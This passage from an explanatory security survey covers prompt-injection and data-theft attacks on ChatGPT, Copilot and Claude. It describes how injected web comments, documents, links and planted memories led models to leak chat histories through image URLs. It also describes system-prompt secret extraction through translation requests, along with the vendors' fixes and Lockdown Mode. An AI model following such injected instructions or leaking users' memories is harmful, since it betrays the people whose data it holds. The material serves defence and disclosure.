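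| Web page writes to memory (CoSnitch) | Open | Open | Open |

*PromptFiction*, a report by Oasis Security, which specialises in access control for AI agents, describes a similar flaw in Claude's desktop app. Links could open the app and submit a prompt immediately. Anthropic changed the app in version 1.1.2321 so that it fills in the text and waits for the user to send it. The same change would have stopped Reprompt and the link route in CoSnitch from working with a single click.

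A person can still press send without knowing what the message contains. Claude's website already required users to press send when Luz, who works for Oasis, found that the input box did not show certain formatting code from a link. The box might show a request to summarise the news while the model also received hidden instructions. In the full attack, those instructions had Claude search the user's earlier conversations and upload one to the attacker's Anthropic account. The whole message appeared in the chat after sending, so a careful user could notice it, but might be too late to stop the upload. Anthropic has fixed the flaw that hid the text.

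Luz advises stripping formatting code from anything a link supplies. This lets the user see the same text the model gets, but the user still has to read and understand it. The desktop app's chat display folded long messages, so the rest of a message could be hidden below a harmless opening even if it contained no invisible text. Hostile prompts can also be unreadable, like those in *Imprompter*. Someone who has just clicked a button to get a summary also expects to find a prompt in the box and wants to send it.

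With Reprompt, a careful reader would have seen a strange puzzle and an unfamiliar address, and might have stopped. But they could not have known from the text that pressing send would also approve instructions that did not exist yet, including the server's request for their last conversation.

Asking the user to confirm later actions has a related weakness. In one PromptFiction demonstration, the opening message told Claude to do nothing suspicious at first, but to add a hidden connection to the attacker's computer whenever it later wrote program files. The user then asked for a small program. If the app asked for permission to write the file, the user would expect the request and agree, without having approved the hidden connection.

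Applying the leak check to every request would have defeated the instruction to do everything twice. Varonis recommends that safeguards persist across repeated and follow-up actions. But the check still has to recognise sensitive data, which can be harder when the data is encoded, as it was in CoSnitch. A summary in the model's own words may also pass the check, as it could have in Check Point's medical demonstration. Checking every request therefore reduces what an attacker can take, but doesn't restore the user's control of the session.

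None of the three repairs blocks the memory route. The user typed and sent the request for a summary, and the hostile text was on the web page, so showing the contents of the input box would not reveal it. A leak check would not catch the attack either, because no private data had to leave. To block this route, Copilot would have to ask the user before saving a note, or refuse to save one while an untrusted web page is in its context.

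Vendors can defend against prompts in links better than against pasted prompts, because a page that fills its input box from a URL can record exactly which words came from the link. Copilot had this information but lost it by submitting the words as an ordinary user message. Varonis advises vendors to treat text from links as untrusted at every later step as well as the first. Luz proposes that the product ask for approval before the model uses any tool in response to the first message, which would have interrupted both Copilot attacks at their first fetch or mailbox search.

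The rule that David C repeats would go further, because it lowers the model's privileges to those of the text's author. A conversation that began with a link would have no access to past chats, memory or connected accounts while the link's words remained in the context, even if the user typed everything else. A link could still ask for a summary of a public page, but a user who wanted tomorrow's appointments would have to type that request in a new conversation.

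## ChatGPT's separate search model, saved memories and past chats

OpenAI uses this kind of separation for web pages. When ChatGPT opens a page, a second model called SearchGPT reads it without access to the user's saved memories or the rest of the conversation. A hostile page can mislead SearchGPT but can't extract that private data from it. *HackedGPT*, a November 2025 report by the security company Tenable, describes this separation and a way to bypass it.

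Tenable's researchers worked out by experiment that ChatGPT used a separate model for browsing. The model called itself SearchGPT while browsing and ChatGPT while talking to the user. One test account had a saved memory asking for emojis in replies, but SearchGPT's answers did not follow it. They also found SearchGPT very easy to compromise by injection, so the user's safety depended on the separation between the two models.

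### How an instruction passed through the answer

The attacker first has to get hostile text in front of SearchGPT. One way is to post it in the comment section of a popular blog or news site, where anyone can write. A user can also run into hostile text just by asking a question. Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) describes websites that researchers built to show ordinary content to human visitors and Bing, but an injected instruction to OpenAI's crawler. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about an obscure subject that one of the sites covered, it searched the web, and the hidden instruction changed its answer.

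The theft of private data took five steps:

1. The attacker posts a comment under a blog article, with an instruction for SearchGPT in it.
2. The user asks ChatGPT to summarise the article. SearchGPT reads the page, follows the comment and ends its summary with a second instruction, this one meant for ChatGPT.
3. The summary enters the conversation. The user sees nothing odd, because a display bug on the ChatGPT website hides the added part.
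4. The user sends a follow-up message. ChatGPT reads the conversation so far, finds the second instruction and obeys it.
5. ChatGPT puts images in its reply that carry private data to the attacker's server. The researchers had also found a way past the link-safety check that should have blocked them.

Tenable calls this technique Conversation Injection. Like the calendar attack on Gemini, it takes effect one turn late.

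The separation did keep the memories from SearchGPT, and according to Tenable, a prompt injection against SearchGPT alone could not have leaked anything of value. But ChatGPT needs SearchGPT's answer to discuss the page with the user, and the attacker could influence every word of that answer. When the answer entered the conversation, ChatGPT processed it alongside the memories and acted on it with the user's permissions. The answer also appeared on ChatGPT's own side of the conversation, and ChatGPT did not recognise that another model had written it.

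Any design that reads untrusted text in isolation has this weakness if it passes free text back to the privileged model. A summary of a hostile page is still untrusted text, even when the provider's own model wrote it. A designer could limit the answer to a format that can't hold an instruction, such as a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. Alternatively, ordinary software could show the answer to the user without the privileged model reading it, as in the dual-model pattern. Either choice makes the chatbot less useful, since someone who has just read a summary often wants to ask about it.

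Even a perfect barrier between the models would not protect the answer from manipulation. In another of Tenable's demonstrations, SearchGPT followed instructions in a comment and added a link to a malicious site at the end of its summary. The attack relied on the user trusting the link and needed no private data or anything from the main model.

Most of this research used GPT-4o. The researchers then repeated three of the attacks on GPT-5: the malicious link, the hostile search result and the theft after a follow-up message.

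### What a new conversation already contains

Private data can be in a ChatGPT conversation before the user types anything. OpenAI introduced saved memories in April 2024. ChatGPT created them during conversations, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. A year later, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well as saved memories.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to print its own instructions and described them in *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a May 2025 post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He reported that the provider's instructions for a new conversation included the following personal material. The counts are mostly from his main account.

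| Part | What it held |
|---|---|
| Saved memories | Dated notes, such as the user's home city |
| Response preferences | 15 assumptions about how the user likes answers |
| Past topics | 8 notes on earlier conversations, some more than a year old |
| User insights | 14 facts, including name, occupation and city |
| Recent conversations | About 40 chats, each with its time, a short summary and every message the user had typed, but none of ChatGPT's replies |
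| Usage data | Up to 17 items, such as account name, country, device and subscription |

A model can make errors when it prints its own instructions, and Rehberger caught ChatGPT inventing a few details. He checked the results on a second account and thinks they are close to the truth. The details have probably changed since. OpenAI's current help page mentions a memory summary, files in the user's library and connected apps as other places where remembered information may appear.

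ChatGPT loaded the same profile and recent messages into each session, whether or not they were relevant to the user's question. Willison had guessed that it searched old chats as needed, but Rehberger found no sign of a search. He asked three times about distinctive conversations from about a year earlier, and ChatGPT had no information about them.

Suppose the user with the payslip asks about the tax deduction on Monday and types the salary into the question. On Thursday, the same user starts a new conversation and pastes only the stranger's article, but the salary is still in the context. This weakens the common advice, also part of Meta's Rule of Two, to start a new session for a risky task, because a new session has a fresh context only if the product leaves earlier sessions out of it.

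Memory also makes it harder to treat the provider's instructions as trusted text. Rehberger's description does not distinguish typed text from pasted text, and ChatGPT receives both in the same message, so an article pasted into one chat may well appear in the provider's instructions for a later chat. He also found that an attacker could, with some effort, get a very limited injection into the short summary of a past chat.

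### One document and the last forty conversations

Later in 2025, Rehberger showed that a stranger could take this material. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, the user asked ChatGPT to work on a web page or PDF that the attacker had written. The document made ChatGPT copy the recent conversations from its own instructions into the address of an image on a Microsoft cloud storage domain, which ChatGPT treated as safe. Anyone can rent space on that domain and read the log of requests to it, so the request for the image put the conversations in Rehberger's log.

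The demonstration extracted only the recent conversations, but Rehberger says the same method works for memories, the user profile and anything else in the context. He gave no success rate. He withheld the injection text because he had no confirmation of a fix.

The PDF version also shows a gap in the separation that Tenable studied. Tenable reports that SearchGPT handles browsing, but an uploaded document presumably goes straight to the main model, which has the memories in its context, so the attacker doesn't need to pass an instruction through SearchGPT's answer.

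Samoilenko's attack and the *Imprompter* attack took data from the conversation that held the hostile prompt, so a user who kept sensitive matters in separate chats would have lost little. That habit gives much less protection against Rehberger's document, because OpenAI's memory feature had already made information from the separate chats available in the current one.

Rehberger had already attacked text that ChatGPT carries between conversations, including saved memories. In 2023, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* demonstrated an attack using *custom instructions*, then a new feature, which lets users write standing requests that ChatGPT applies to every exchange. One such request made ChatGPT end each reply with an image whose address summarised the user's message and the answer. Rehberger compared it to the forwarding rules that intruders set up after breaking into a mailbox.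 The demonstration began with the request already in place, so an attacker would first have needed access to the settings or a user willing to paste it there, and it captured only later exchanges. By 2025, an attacker needed only a document to also reach what the user had said weeks before.

### Whether a model can guard its own instructions

Before chatbots had memory, a leak of the provider's instructions mostly embarrassed the provider or exposed a developer's password, but now it can also reveal the user's personal information. OpenAI could instruct ChatGPT not to reveal that information, and two studies from 2026 tested how well such instructions work.

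In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tried to extract a secret from 363 models. These were all the text models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. In the project, called Nevan, they gave each model a system prompt with a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, then wrote to the model as its user. A model failed if the exact code appeared in any reply.

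The agent got the code from 296 models, or 82%. Excluding 17 that were unavailable or could not hold a text conversation, the rate was 86%. Simple requests were enough in most cases. Asking for a French translation of the instructions worked on 116 models, and asking for a simpler English version worked on 67 more. The agent tried French first and then moved on to the models that remained, so these counts don't show that French works best.

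The 50 models that kept the code include many of the newest from large companies, such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7. In the last phase of the campaign, about 2,700 conversations produced only one capture. Newer models therefore seem much better at keeping the code, although an untried method might still work on them.

Memories might be easier to protect than the code in the Nevan game, because the attacker in a chat session is a stranger whose text a model should rank below the user's, while the attacker in the game is the user. But the code never belongs in a reply, whereas a user may reasonably ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them, so an order to reveal nothing would disable the feature. ChatGPT would have to judge who prompted the disclosure and where the reply will go, and Nevan did not test that.

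In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared instructions inside the prompt with a check outside the model. They put three secrets in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, turned off its built-in safety filters, and had an agent attack it for up to 500 rounds. The agent wrote ten messages per round, kept the most successful and rewrote them for the next. A score of 1 meant full disclosure, and each secret counted for 0.3.

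| Defence | Round in which the score first reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages for attacks | 39 |
| Ordering the model not to reveal credentials | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking the system prompt above the user's text | 247 |
| Placing security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| All of the above together | Not in 500 rounds |
| Software filter on replies | Not in 500 rounds |

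After only 25 rounds, none of the individual defences had failed this badly. A short test would have made several of them look sound.

The filter blocked any reply containing pieces of the system prompt, and it had no leaks. Deep and colleagues count 15,000 attacks in its stress test, although six runs of the length they describe would come to 30,000. They conclude that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. The combined defences are a partial exception, because the worst of their 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks scored 0.1, which is too low to include even one of the secrets.

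The filter's perfect record is also partly due to how the researchers measured leaks. They matched text, much as the filter did, so a reply that got past the filter was very unlikely to be counted as a leak. They acknowledge that both methods would have missed a paraphrased or encoded secret. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

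The outside check therefore protected a known string, such as a password, better than any single instruction did. Memories are harder to filter because a fact like "The user lives in Seattle" can appear in a reply in any language or wording, and often the reply should include it. The researchers' other advice, to keep secrets out of the prompt, may suit memories better. If a product fetched a past conversation only when the user asked about it, a malicious article pasted into an unrelated chat could expose much less.

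### Harmless history as material for a later attack

Stolen conversations can also help an attacker write the next injection. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can read a harmless conversation between a user and an AI agent but cannot change it. The attacker later places one hostile message where the agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page. The message uses a true detail from the conversation to justify an action the user never requested. If the conversation mentions a failed bank transfer, for example, the agent can mistake a payment to the attacker for the step that completes the transfer.

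A model wrote each five-message conversation, starting from real collections of customer-service and booking dialogues. The researchers then tested the attack on two sets of simulated tasks. In AgentDojo, agents handle banking, travel, office work and Slack messages. InjecAgent tests whether agents can be made to cause direct harm or steal data.

| Attack | Success on AgentDojo | Success on InjecAgent |
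|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's standard injection | 20.3% | 40.8% |
| ChatInject, the best earlier method tested | 32.3% | 85.8% |
| ContextLure | 33.8% | 87.3% |

The paper's abstract gives 67.4% for AgentDojo, but in the detailed results that figure is the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completed under attack. ContextLure's gain over the standard injection is large, but its gain over ChatInject, which does not use the conversation history, is only 1.5 percentage points on each set. Results also varied widely between models. On AgentDojo, ContextLure succeeded in 11.2% of cases with GLM-5.1 and 41.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

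In a separate AgentDojo experiment, Han and colleagues measured the effect of the conversation history alone. A plain injection worked in 24.6% of cases. Adding a detail from the conversation raised this to 29.5%, making the message sound more urgent without that detail raised it to 38.0%, and doing both raised it to 44.6%. Knowledge of the conversation thus added about five to seven percentage points, while urgent wording added about 13 to 15.

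The same experiment tested five defences against the full attack. A separate program that detects injections cut the attack's success rate to 6.2%, and a commercial detector cut it to 16.5%. Three defences that changed the prompt left it between 19.4% and 27.6%. Checks outside the model did best here too, but even with the better detector, the agent completed only 28.2% of the user's tasks.

ContextLure assumes that the attacker can already read the conversation. An attack like Rehberger's could provide that access, since it sends the attacker the user's own messages from about forty chats, but neither study tested the two steps together. Even after the vendor fixes the leak, the attacker still has the messages they have read. If they know that the user recently asked about a tax deduction, they can send an email about it next month for the user's assistant to find.

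### Compromises that return

The comment attack affects one conversation. If the user starts another, ChatGPT no longer reads the hostile summary, and the attacker has only the data already sent out. Other attacks get ChatGPT to save the instruction, which it then reads at the start of every new conversation, even if the original page or file never appears again.

Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how SearchGPT, which could not write memories itself, could give an answer that led ChatGPT to write one. In a demonstration on GPT-4o, ChatGPT saved a note that the user wanted every response to include the elements that leaked private data. From then on, each message the user sent in any conversation caused another leak. The user's main clue was a small notice that ChatGPT had updated its memory.

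*ZombieAgent*, a report from another security company, Radware, describes a version that begins with a shared file. After the user shared the file once, ChatGPT saved the attacker's rules. It then carried out the attacker's task before answering each later question, even in a new chat. The notes that CoSnitch planted in Copilot persisted in the same way.

A saved note is also more useful to an attacker than an injected article, because it enters the context as part of the provider's instructions and reads like a user preference. The planted preferences that lasted in Wang's experiments were in the same position. An instruction in an article may lose influence as the conversation continues, but the product adds a saved note to the context again in each session.

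A compromise can expose earlier chats without affecting later ones. Rehberger's document, for example, could steal forty earlier conversations and leave nothing behind. A planted note could instead steal nothing but make ChatGPT recommend a certain company from then on. Ending the session does not undo the theft of old chats or remove the note.

Deleting the conversation may not remove the note either, because OpenAI says a saved memory can survive the deletion of the chat that produced it. To remove remembered information, the user has to delete both the memory and the chat, and also check the memory summary, other chats, library files and connected apps. The changes can take time to take effect. A user who becomes suspicious of an article therefore has to look for its effects in several places, and may not know what to look for.

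### Which flaws OpenAI has fixed

Like Copilot, ChatGPT once let a link submit a prompt as soon as the page loaded. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), the company reported this weakness in April 2025. OpenAI announced a fix for all users on 30 April, but six days later Tenable found that the problem persisted. In July, OpenAI made ChatGPT check whether the visitor had come from another website before submitting anything automatically.

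Reports on fixes for the other flaws are less complete. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features* reports that OpenAI patched some of Tenable's findings while others still worked on GPT-5, but does not list which. Radware's memory attack was fixed on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

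| Flaw | Reported to OpenAI | Last public status |
|---|---|---|
| Image leak used with custom instructions | April 2023 | OpenAI began to restrict it in December 2023 |
| Document that sends out past chats | October 2024 | No confirmed fix when Embrace The Red published in 2025 |
| Hostile search results | December 2024 | Unfixed in March 2025; later shown on GPT-5 |
| Instruction passed through SearchGPT's answer | December 2024 | Unfixed in March 2025; later shown on GPT-5 |
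| Memory written through SearchGPT's answer | December 2024 | Unfixed in March 2025; shown only on GPT-4o |
| Link that submits a prompt | April 2025 | Second fix in July 2025 |
| Memory rules planted by a shared file | By December 2025 | Fixed in December 2025 |

The October 2024 report described the gap in the link-safety check before ChatGPT could draw on past chats. The gap was still open when OpenAI added that feature in April 2025. The feature put data from earlier conversations into the context, so a leak that had exposed the current conversation now exposed earlier ones too.

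Even a successful fix mainly blocks new attempts. A memory that a page planted before the fix stays until someone deletes it, and ChatGPT can keep reading it in each new conversation as something the user asked for.

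## Closing outbound channels, from image links to Lockdown Mode

A company that can't stop its model from following instructions in a stranger's text can still try to stop the session's data from leaving. OpenAI has tried this with ChatGPT since 2023. At first it restricted only images in replies, but by 2026 users could opt in to restrictions on most features that connect to the web. If every outbound channel is closed, the attacker doesn't receive the user's payslip, though a false summary or a planted memory can still do harm.

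### How an image request carries data

A chatbot writes its reply in Markdown, which is plain text with formatting marks that the application turns into headings, links and pictures. For a picture, the reply contains only a web address. The user's browser requests the picture from that address as soon as it displays the reply.

A hostile passage can get the model to put private data into the address of an image link, as in Samoilenko's 2023 attack on ChatGPT. The browser then sends that data to the attacker's server when it requests the image. The server records the request, so the attack works even if no picture comes back. The user doesn't have to click anything, and the model only writes text, so a safeguard that monitors tool use has nothing to check.

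Samoilenko's attack needed the user to paste the hostile text, but Rehberger showed in the same year that an attack could work without this step. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes his attack on the Microsoft chatbot that later became Copilot. The chatbot could read the web page a user was viewing, and the hostile text was on that page. An attacker could have placed it there through a comment or an advertisement. Bing Chat came under the text's control immediately and followed its instruction to add the image a couple of turns later. The image's address held a short encoded summary of the page and the conversation, and a secret from further down the page.

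Rehberger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it was fixed. He could observe only one part of the fix, a content security policy, which lists the sources a site's pages may load content from. Bing's policy allowed images from four addresses, all Microsoft's. The browser enforces the policy whatever the model writes, so it would not request the attacker's image address even if a reply contained it.

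### The link-safety check and lists of approved domains

In December 2023, OpenAI began checking outside images rather than blocking them all. Before displaying one, ChatGPT's web page sent the image's address to OpenAI's servers to check whether it was safe. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called this "a half-baked solution". The iPhone app didn't have the check yet, so users who read the same reply there had no protection. He also expected that a clever attacker could get data past the check by hiding it in a file name or a subdomain, the part of an address that comes before a site's main name.

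The later bypasses exploited sites that the check approved. In 2025, Rehberger used a document to send earlier chats to storage that anyone could rent on an approved Microsoft domain. Tenable also found a way past the check.

A company that approves a domain assumes that nobody hostile can read what arrives there. That is reasonable for a server that only the vendor uses, but not for storage that anyone can rent. A link shortener is no safer, because it forwards visitors to whatever address its customer chose. Other sites copy part of a request into their response, which can let an attacker make text appear to come from a trusted site. The owner of an approved domain can also add such a service later without telling the companies that approved it.

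Microsoft avoided most of these problems with Bing because it ran all four addresses on the list. A chatbot that shows news photographs, maps and product pictures needs a much longer list, and the vendor must understand the services on each site it adds.

Checking the content of each address doesn't fully solve the problem either. Encoded data can look like an ordinary file name, and even a choice between two harmless addresses can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question. The vendor gets a firmer guarantee by blocking the request altogether, but then whatever needed the request no longer works.

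### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI made that trade available as an option in 2026. Its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, dated 13 February, announced Lockdown Mode for organisations on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, whose administrators decide which members get it. On 4 June, OpenAI began to extend it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves.

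OpenAI describes the restrictions as deterministic, meaning they apply regardless of the model's input or output. The table shows their effect on a personal account, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web; uploading and generating images still work |
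| Deep research, which compiles long reports from the web | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks by itself | Off |
| Code in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | The user can't approve network access |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off; files that the user uploads still work |
| Connected apps | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Memory, file uploads and sharing of conversations | Unchanged |
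| Use of conversations to improve OpenAI's models | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant | Unchanged |

In Lockdown Mode, a compromised model can still request a web page whose address contains the user's salary, but the request never leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker's server doesn't receive it. Unlike the link-safety check, this protection doesn't depend on software deciding whether the address looks suspicious. The drawback is that search results may be out of date or missing.

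The other two conditions for theft remain. The payslip is still in the session, memory can still bring in older conversations, and the stranger's article still reaches the model. A stored copy of a web page includes any hostile comment that was on the page when OpenAI saved it. OpenAI acknowledges that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still change ChatGPT's behaviour and make its answers wrong. It also doesn't promise that data can't leave, and names enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks.

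A user can't tell from a list of features whether every path is closed. Check Point Research got data out through name lookups from the container where ChatGPT runs Python code, and that container isn't on OpenAI's list. OpenAI finished fixing this leak a week after it announced Lockdown Mode. The mode might also have blocked the lookups, but the list doesn't show whether it would have.

In workspaces that an organisation manages, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off every app, because some work depends on them. Administrators choose which apps to allow and what each may do. OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the result of an action. Reading from a trusted app sends little out, but it may give ChatGPT private data that an attacker could steal. Writing to an app can publish that data. For example, if ChatGPT adds a comment to a shared document, everyone with access to the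 document can read the comment, even though ChatGPT has not contacted any unfamiliar server.

An attack can also enter through connected apps. Radware points out that any email, ticket or shared folder that ChatGPT can read may hold both data worth stealing and hidden instructions. An organisation that lets ChatGPT read mail and write to places outsiders can see could therefore meet all three conditions for theft even with Lockdown Mode on.

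### Who the mode is for

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomes Lockdown Mode. He considers the outbound channel by far the easiest of the three conditions to remove without making a chatbot much less useful, and he values that the restrictions don't rely on another AI system that an attacker could also fool. But he infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect users against a determined attempt to steal data.

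He then added a statement by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who wrote that Lockdown Mode "is not meant for everyone". Stuckey recommends it to people at elevated risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle, and says the loss of functionality is worthwhile for them.

In the statement, Stuckey explains why OpenAI leaves the mode off by default but doesn't dispute Willison's inference. OpenAI nearly concedes the point in its February announcement, where it says that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. It now labels these features "Elevated Risk". In the same announcement, OpenAI says that most users don't need Lockdown Mode. That could be right if attacks are rare, but then the scarcity of attackers would protect most users more than the default settings do.

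The announcement gave executives and security teams at prominent organisations as examples of people who might need the mode. Stuckey's criterion of sensitive data covers many more people. Someone who uploads a payslip and then describes a medical complaint may have an ordinary job, but the session still holds information that a thief could use. OpenAI's June update allows for this by also recommending the mode when a user would accept fewer features in exchange for stricter limits.

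ChatGPT lets a cautious user leave Lockdown Mode on and turn it off only for chats about harmless subjects. This is less safe than it appears, because memory may bring details from last week's chat about health into a chat about a holiday.

### A preview window that escaped the restrictions

In February 2026, the month OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT gained a preview that displays web pages written in a conversation as working pages. These pages can run code, so ChatGPT placed each one inside two nested frames, restricted areas of the window whose contents could not read the application's own data. If a page tried to contact an outside server, ChatGPT asked the user for approval.

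Check Point published a way to escape these frames on 5 November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), the frames' permissions still let a page open popup windows that weren't bound by the frames' restrictions. ChatGPT intercepted the page's attempts to open a window, but the researchers found a route that it missed. Content in the new window could then send data to an outside server even in Lockdown Mode.

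*Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026) describes several uses of the flaw. The most serious affected ChatGPT Classic, the older desktop app (Loupia, 2026, *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*). There the window opened without a click, so a user only had to talk to a malicious GPT for it to send the chat history to an attacker. An attacker could also use the window to show a false update notice or login page. The attack could begin with a malicious GPT, a hostile prompt or a shared conversation.

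OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September by removing both popup permissions from the outer frame. Check Point retested its technique and found it no longer worked. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI made the change on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. Check Point's report describes no use by criminals, though Duggan notes that the report doesn't establish how long the gap had been open.

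The fix is stronger than the protection it replaced because the browser now blocks all popups. Previously, ChatGPT left popups enabled and tried to intercept each one, so a single missed route was enough to let one through. The 2023 link-safety check had the same weakness, because it allowed external images and tried to recognise the dangerous ones.

Duggan observes that the weak point was a convenience feature around the model, and that every such feature opens a path that the security setting must cover. Lockdown Mode was meant to close a conversation's outbound channels, but ChatGPT gained a new one at about the time the mode appeared.

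### A shared link that acted as the user

On 18 October 2026, a month after the popup fix, another team told OpenAI about a way out of the same preview. The team was Parameter Labs, the research group of the security firm Parameter. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker published an ordinary ChatGPT conversation through the normal sharing feature. When a signed-in user opened the link, the attacker's code ran in that user's browser as part of ChatGPT's own website.

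In the most reliable version, the user also had to click the Preview button once. The team later got the preview to open automatically, and this worked in three tests with a separate account.

The preview's frame stopped the code inside it from reading the surrounding ChatGPT page. But browsers let frames exchange messages. The shared conversation also contained an interactive graph, and the mathematics library that drew it left a component running in the main page that accepted messages from any sender. The preview sent content to this component, and the library inserted it into the main page, outside the frame.

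ChatGPT's content security policy then blocked the attacker's own code but allowed scripts from several other sites, including YouTube. A YouTube service copied part of a request into its response, and the browser ran that response as an approved script. The list of trusted domains failed for scripts much as it had for images, although nobody had compromised YouTube. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) points out that removing YouTube from the list would not have fixed the underlying flaw, because an untrusted preview could still have put content into the main page.

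The code could list the user's conversations and open one the user had never shared. In the test, it sent part of that conversation to the researchers' server. According to Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, the code sent the data out through an image reference, the same channel Samoilenko and Rehberger had used three years earlier. Goyal says the team could essentially take over the account.

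OpenAI raised its rating of the flaw to P1, its most serious category, and completed the fix on 26 October. It paid the researchers $5,000, which Willison thought was rather cheap. Parameter tested only with its own accounts and reports no real attacks.

Check Point told The Hacker News that the two findings are different vulnerabilities in the same component. They differ most in what an attacker could reach.

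| | Check Point's flaw | Parameter's flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | A popup could leave the preview's restrictions | The main page accepted content from the preview |
| What the attacker gained | A window that could contact outside servers or deceive the user | The ability to act as the signed-in user |
| Data shown to be at risk | Chat history | Any conversation in the account |
| What the user had to do | Nothing beyond chatting, in ChatGPT Classic | Open a link and, in one version, click once |
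| Fixed | 18 September 2026 | 26 October 2026 |

In Parameter's attack, the confused deputy was the ChatGPT web page, which gave a stranger's content the authority of the user's login. The attack didn't need prompt injection. The victim's model never had to read the shared conversation, so a model that could perfectly recognise hostile instructions would not have helped. Lockdown Mode might not have helped much either. It restricts ChatGPT's features, but code that can act as the user could presumably change the user's settings.

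### Limiting what one session combines

Lockdown Mode closes the same outbound channels in every chat where it is on, including chats with nothing worth stealing. Under Meta's Rule of Two, the restriction depends on what else the session contains, because an unsupervised agent may combine at most two of three risky properties.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) illustrates the choice with a hypothetical email assistant. A spam message contains instructions to send the contents of the inbox to the attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, by running it without access to real private data, or by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

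In the example session, ChatGPT must not communicate externally from turn 3 onwards, because the context then contains both the payslip and the article. It must not load outside images, make live web requests or use apps that send or change anything. Lockdown Mode enforces most of these restrictions.

Lockdown Mode doesn't quite satisfy Meta's rule, though, because it leaves memory on. The rule's third property covers changing things as well as communicating, and a saved memory changes what later sessions contain. Text in the article could still lead ChatGPT to save one. To follow the rule strictly, the user would also have to stop ChatGPT from saving memories before pasting the article.

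The user could instead plan the session around one of the other properties:

| Property removed | What the user does | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Keeps the article out of the conversation | The summary |
| Private data | Summarises the article in a new chat, with memory off and no connected accounts | Any comparison of the article with the payslip |
| External communication and changes | Turns Lockdown Mode on and memory off | Live web pages, outside images and actions in apps |

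The new chat is the best choice for a plain summary, since ChatGPT doesn't need the payslip to summarise an article. If the article is about tax deductions and the user wants to know whether its advice applies to the payslip, ChatGPT needs both in one context, so the outbound channel is the feature to give up.

The order of steps can also help. Meta allows an agent to start with open web access and no private data, then irreversibly turn off communication before opening the private material. A ChatGPT user could research tax rules on the live web, turn on Lockdown Mode and then upload the payslip. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages, with any malicious instructions in them, are still in the context. But the user can turn Lockdown Mode off for that chat, and OpenAI's help page mentions no exception for chats that contain private files.

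The two approaches differ most on human approval. Meta accepts a session with all three properties if a person supervises it, while admitting that people may confirm a warning without thinking. In Lockdown Mode, users can't approve network access for Canvas code, which is less convenient but protects those who would have approved it.

Meta doesn't present its rule as complete protection. The rule doesn't cover lesser effects of prompt injection, such as misinformation in a reply. But a false reply can sometimes get the user to hand over what the attacker couldn't take directly.

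### The user's screen as a remaining channel

Even with every network feature off, ChatGPT has to show its answer to the user. *ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso on 29 May 2026, shows what an attacker can do with that answer. The researchers used the Firefox browser, which can pass the page a user is viewing to ChatGPT for a summary. They added hostile text to the description page of a software project. ChatGPT summarised the project properly, then displayed a notice that someone had added a new device to the user's account. The notice included a link to the researchers' website.

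The link was live, and ChatGPT did not mark it or the notice as coming from the web page. The notice had the same formatting and tone as the rest of the answer, so a user could easily take it for a message from OpenAI. The attack also worked with an ordinary web page that the researchers hosted. Permiso says Firefox was not at fault, because it only passed the page along.

In another version, ChatGPT displayed a QR code containing the address of the attacker's page. The address never appeared as text on the user's computer, so the computer couldn't check it and warn the user if the link was dangerous. The phone that scanned the code opened the page directly.

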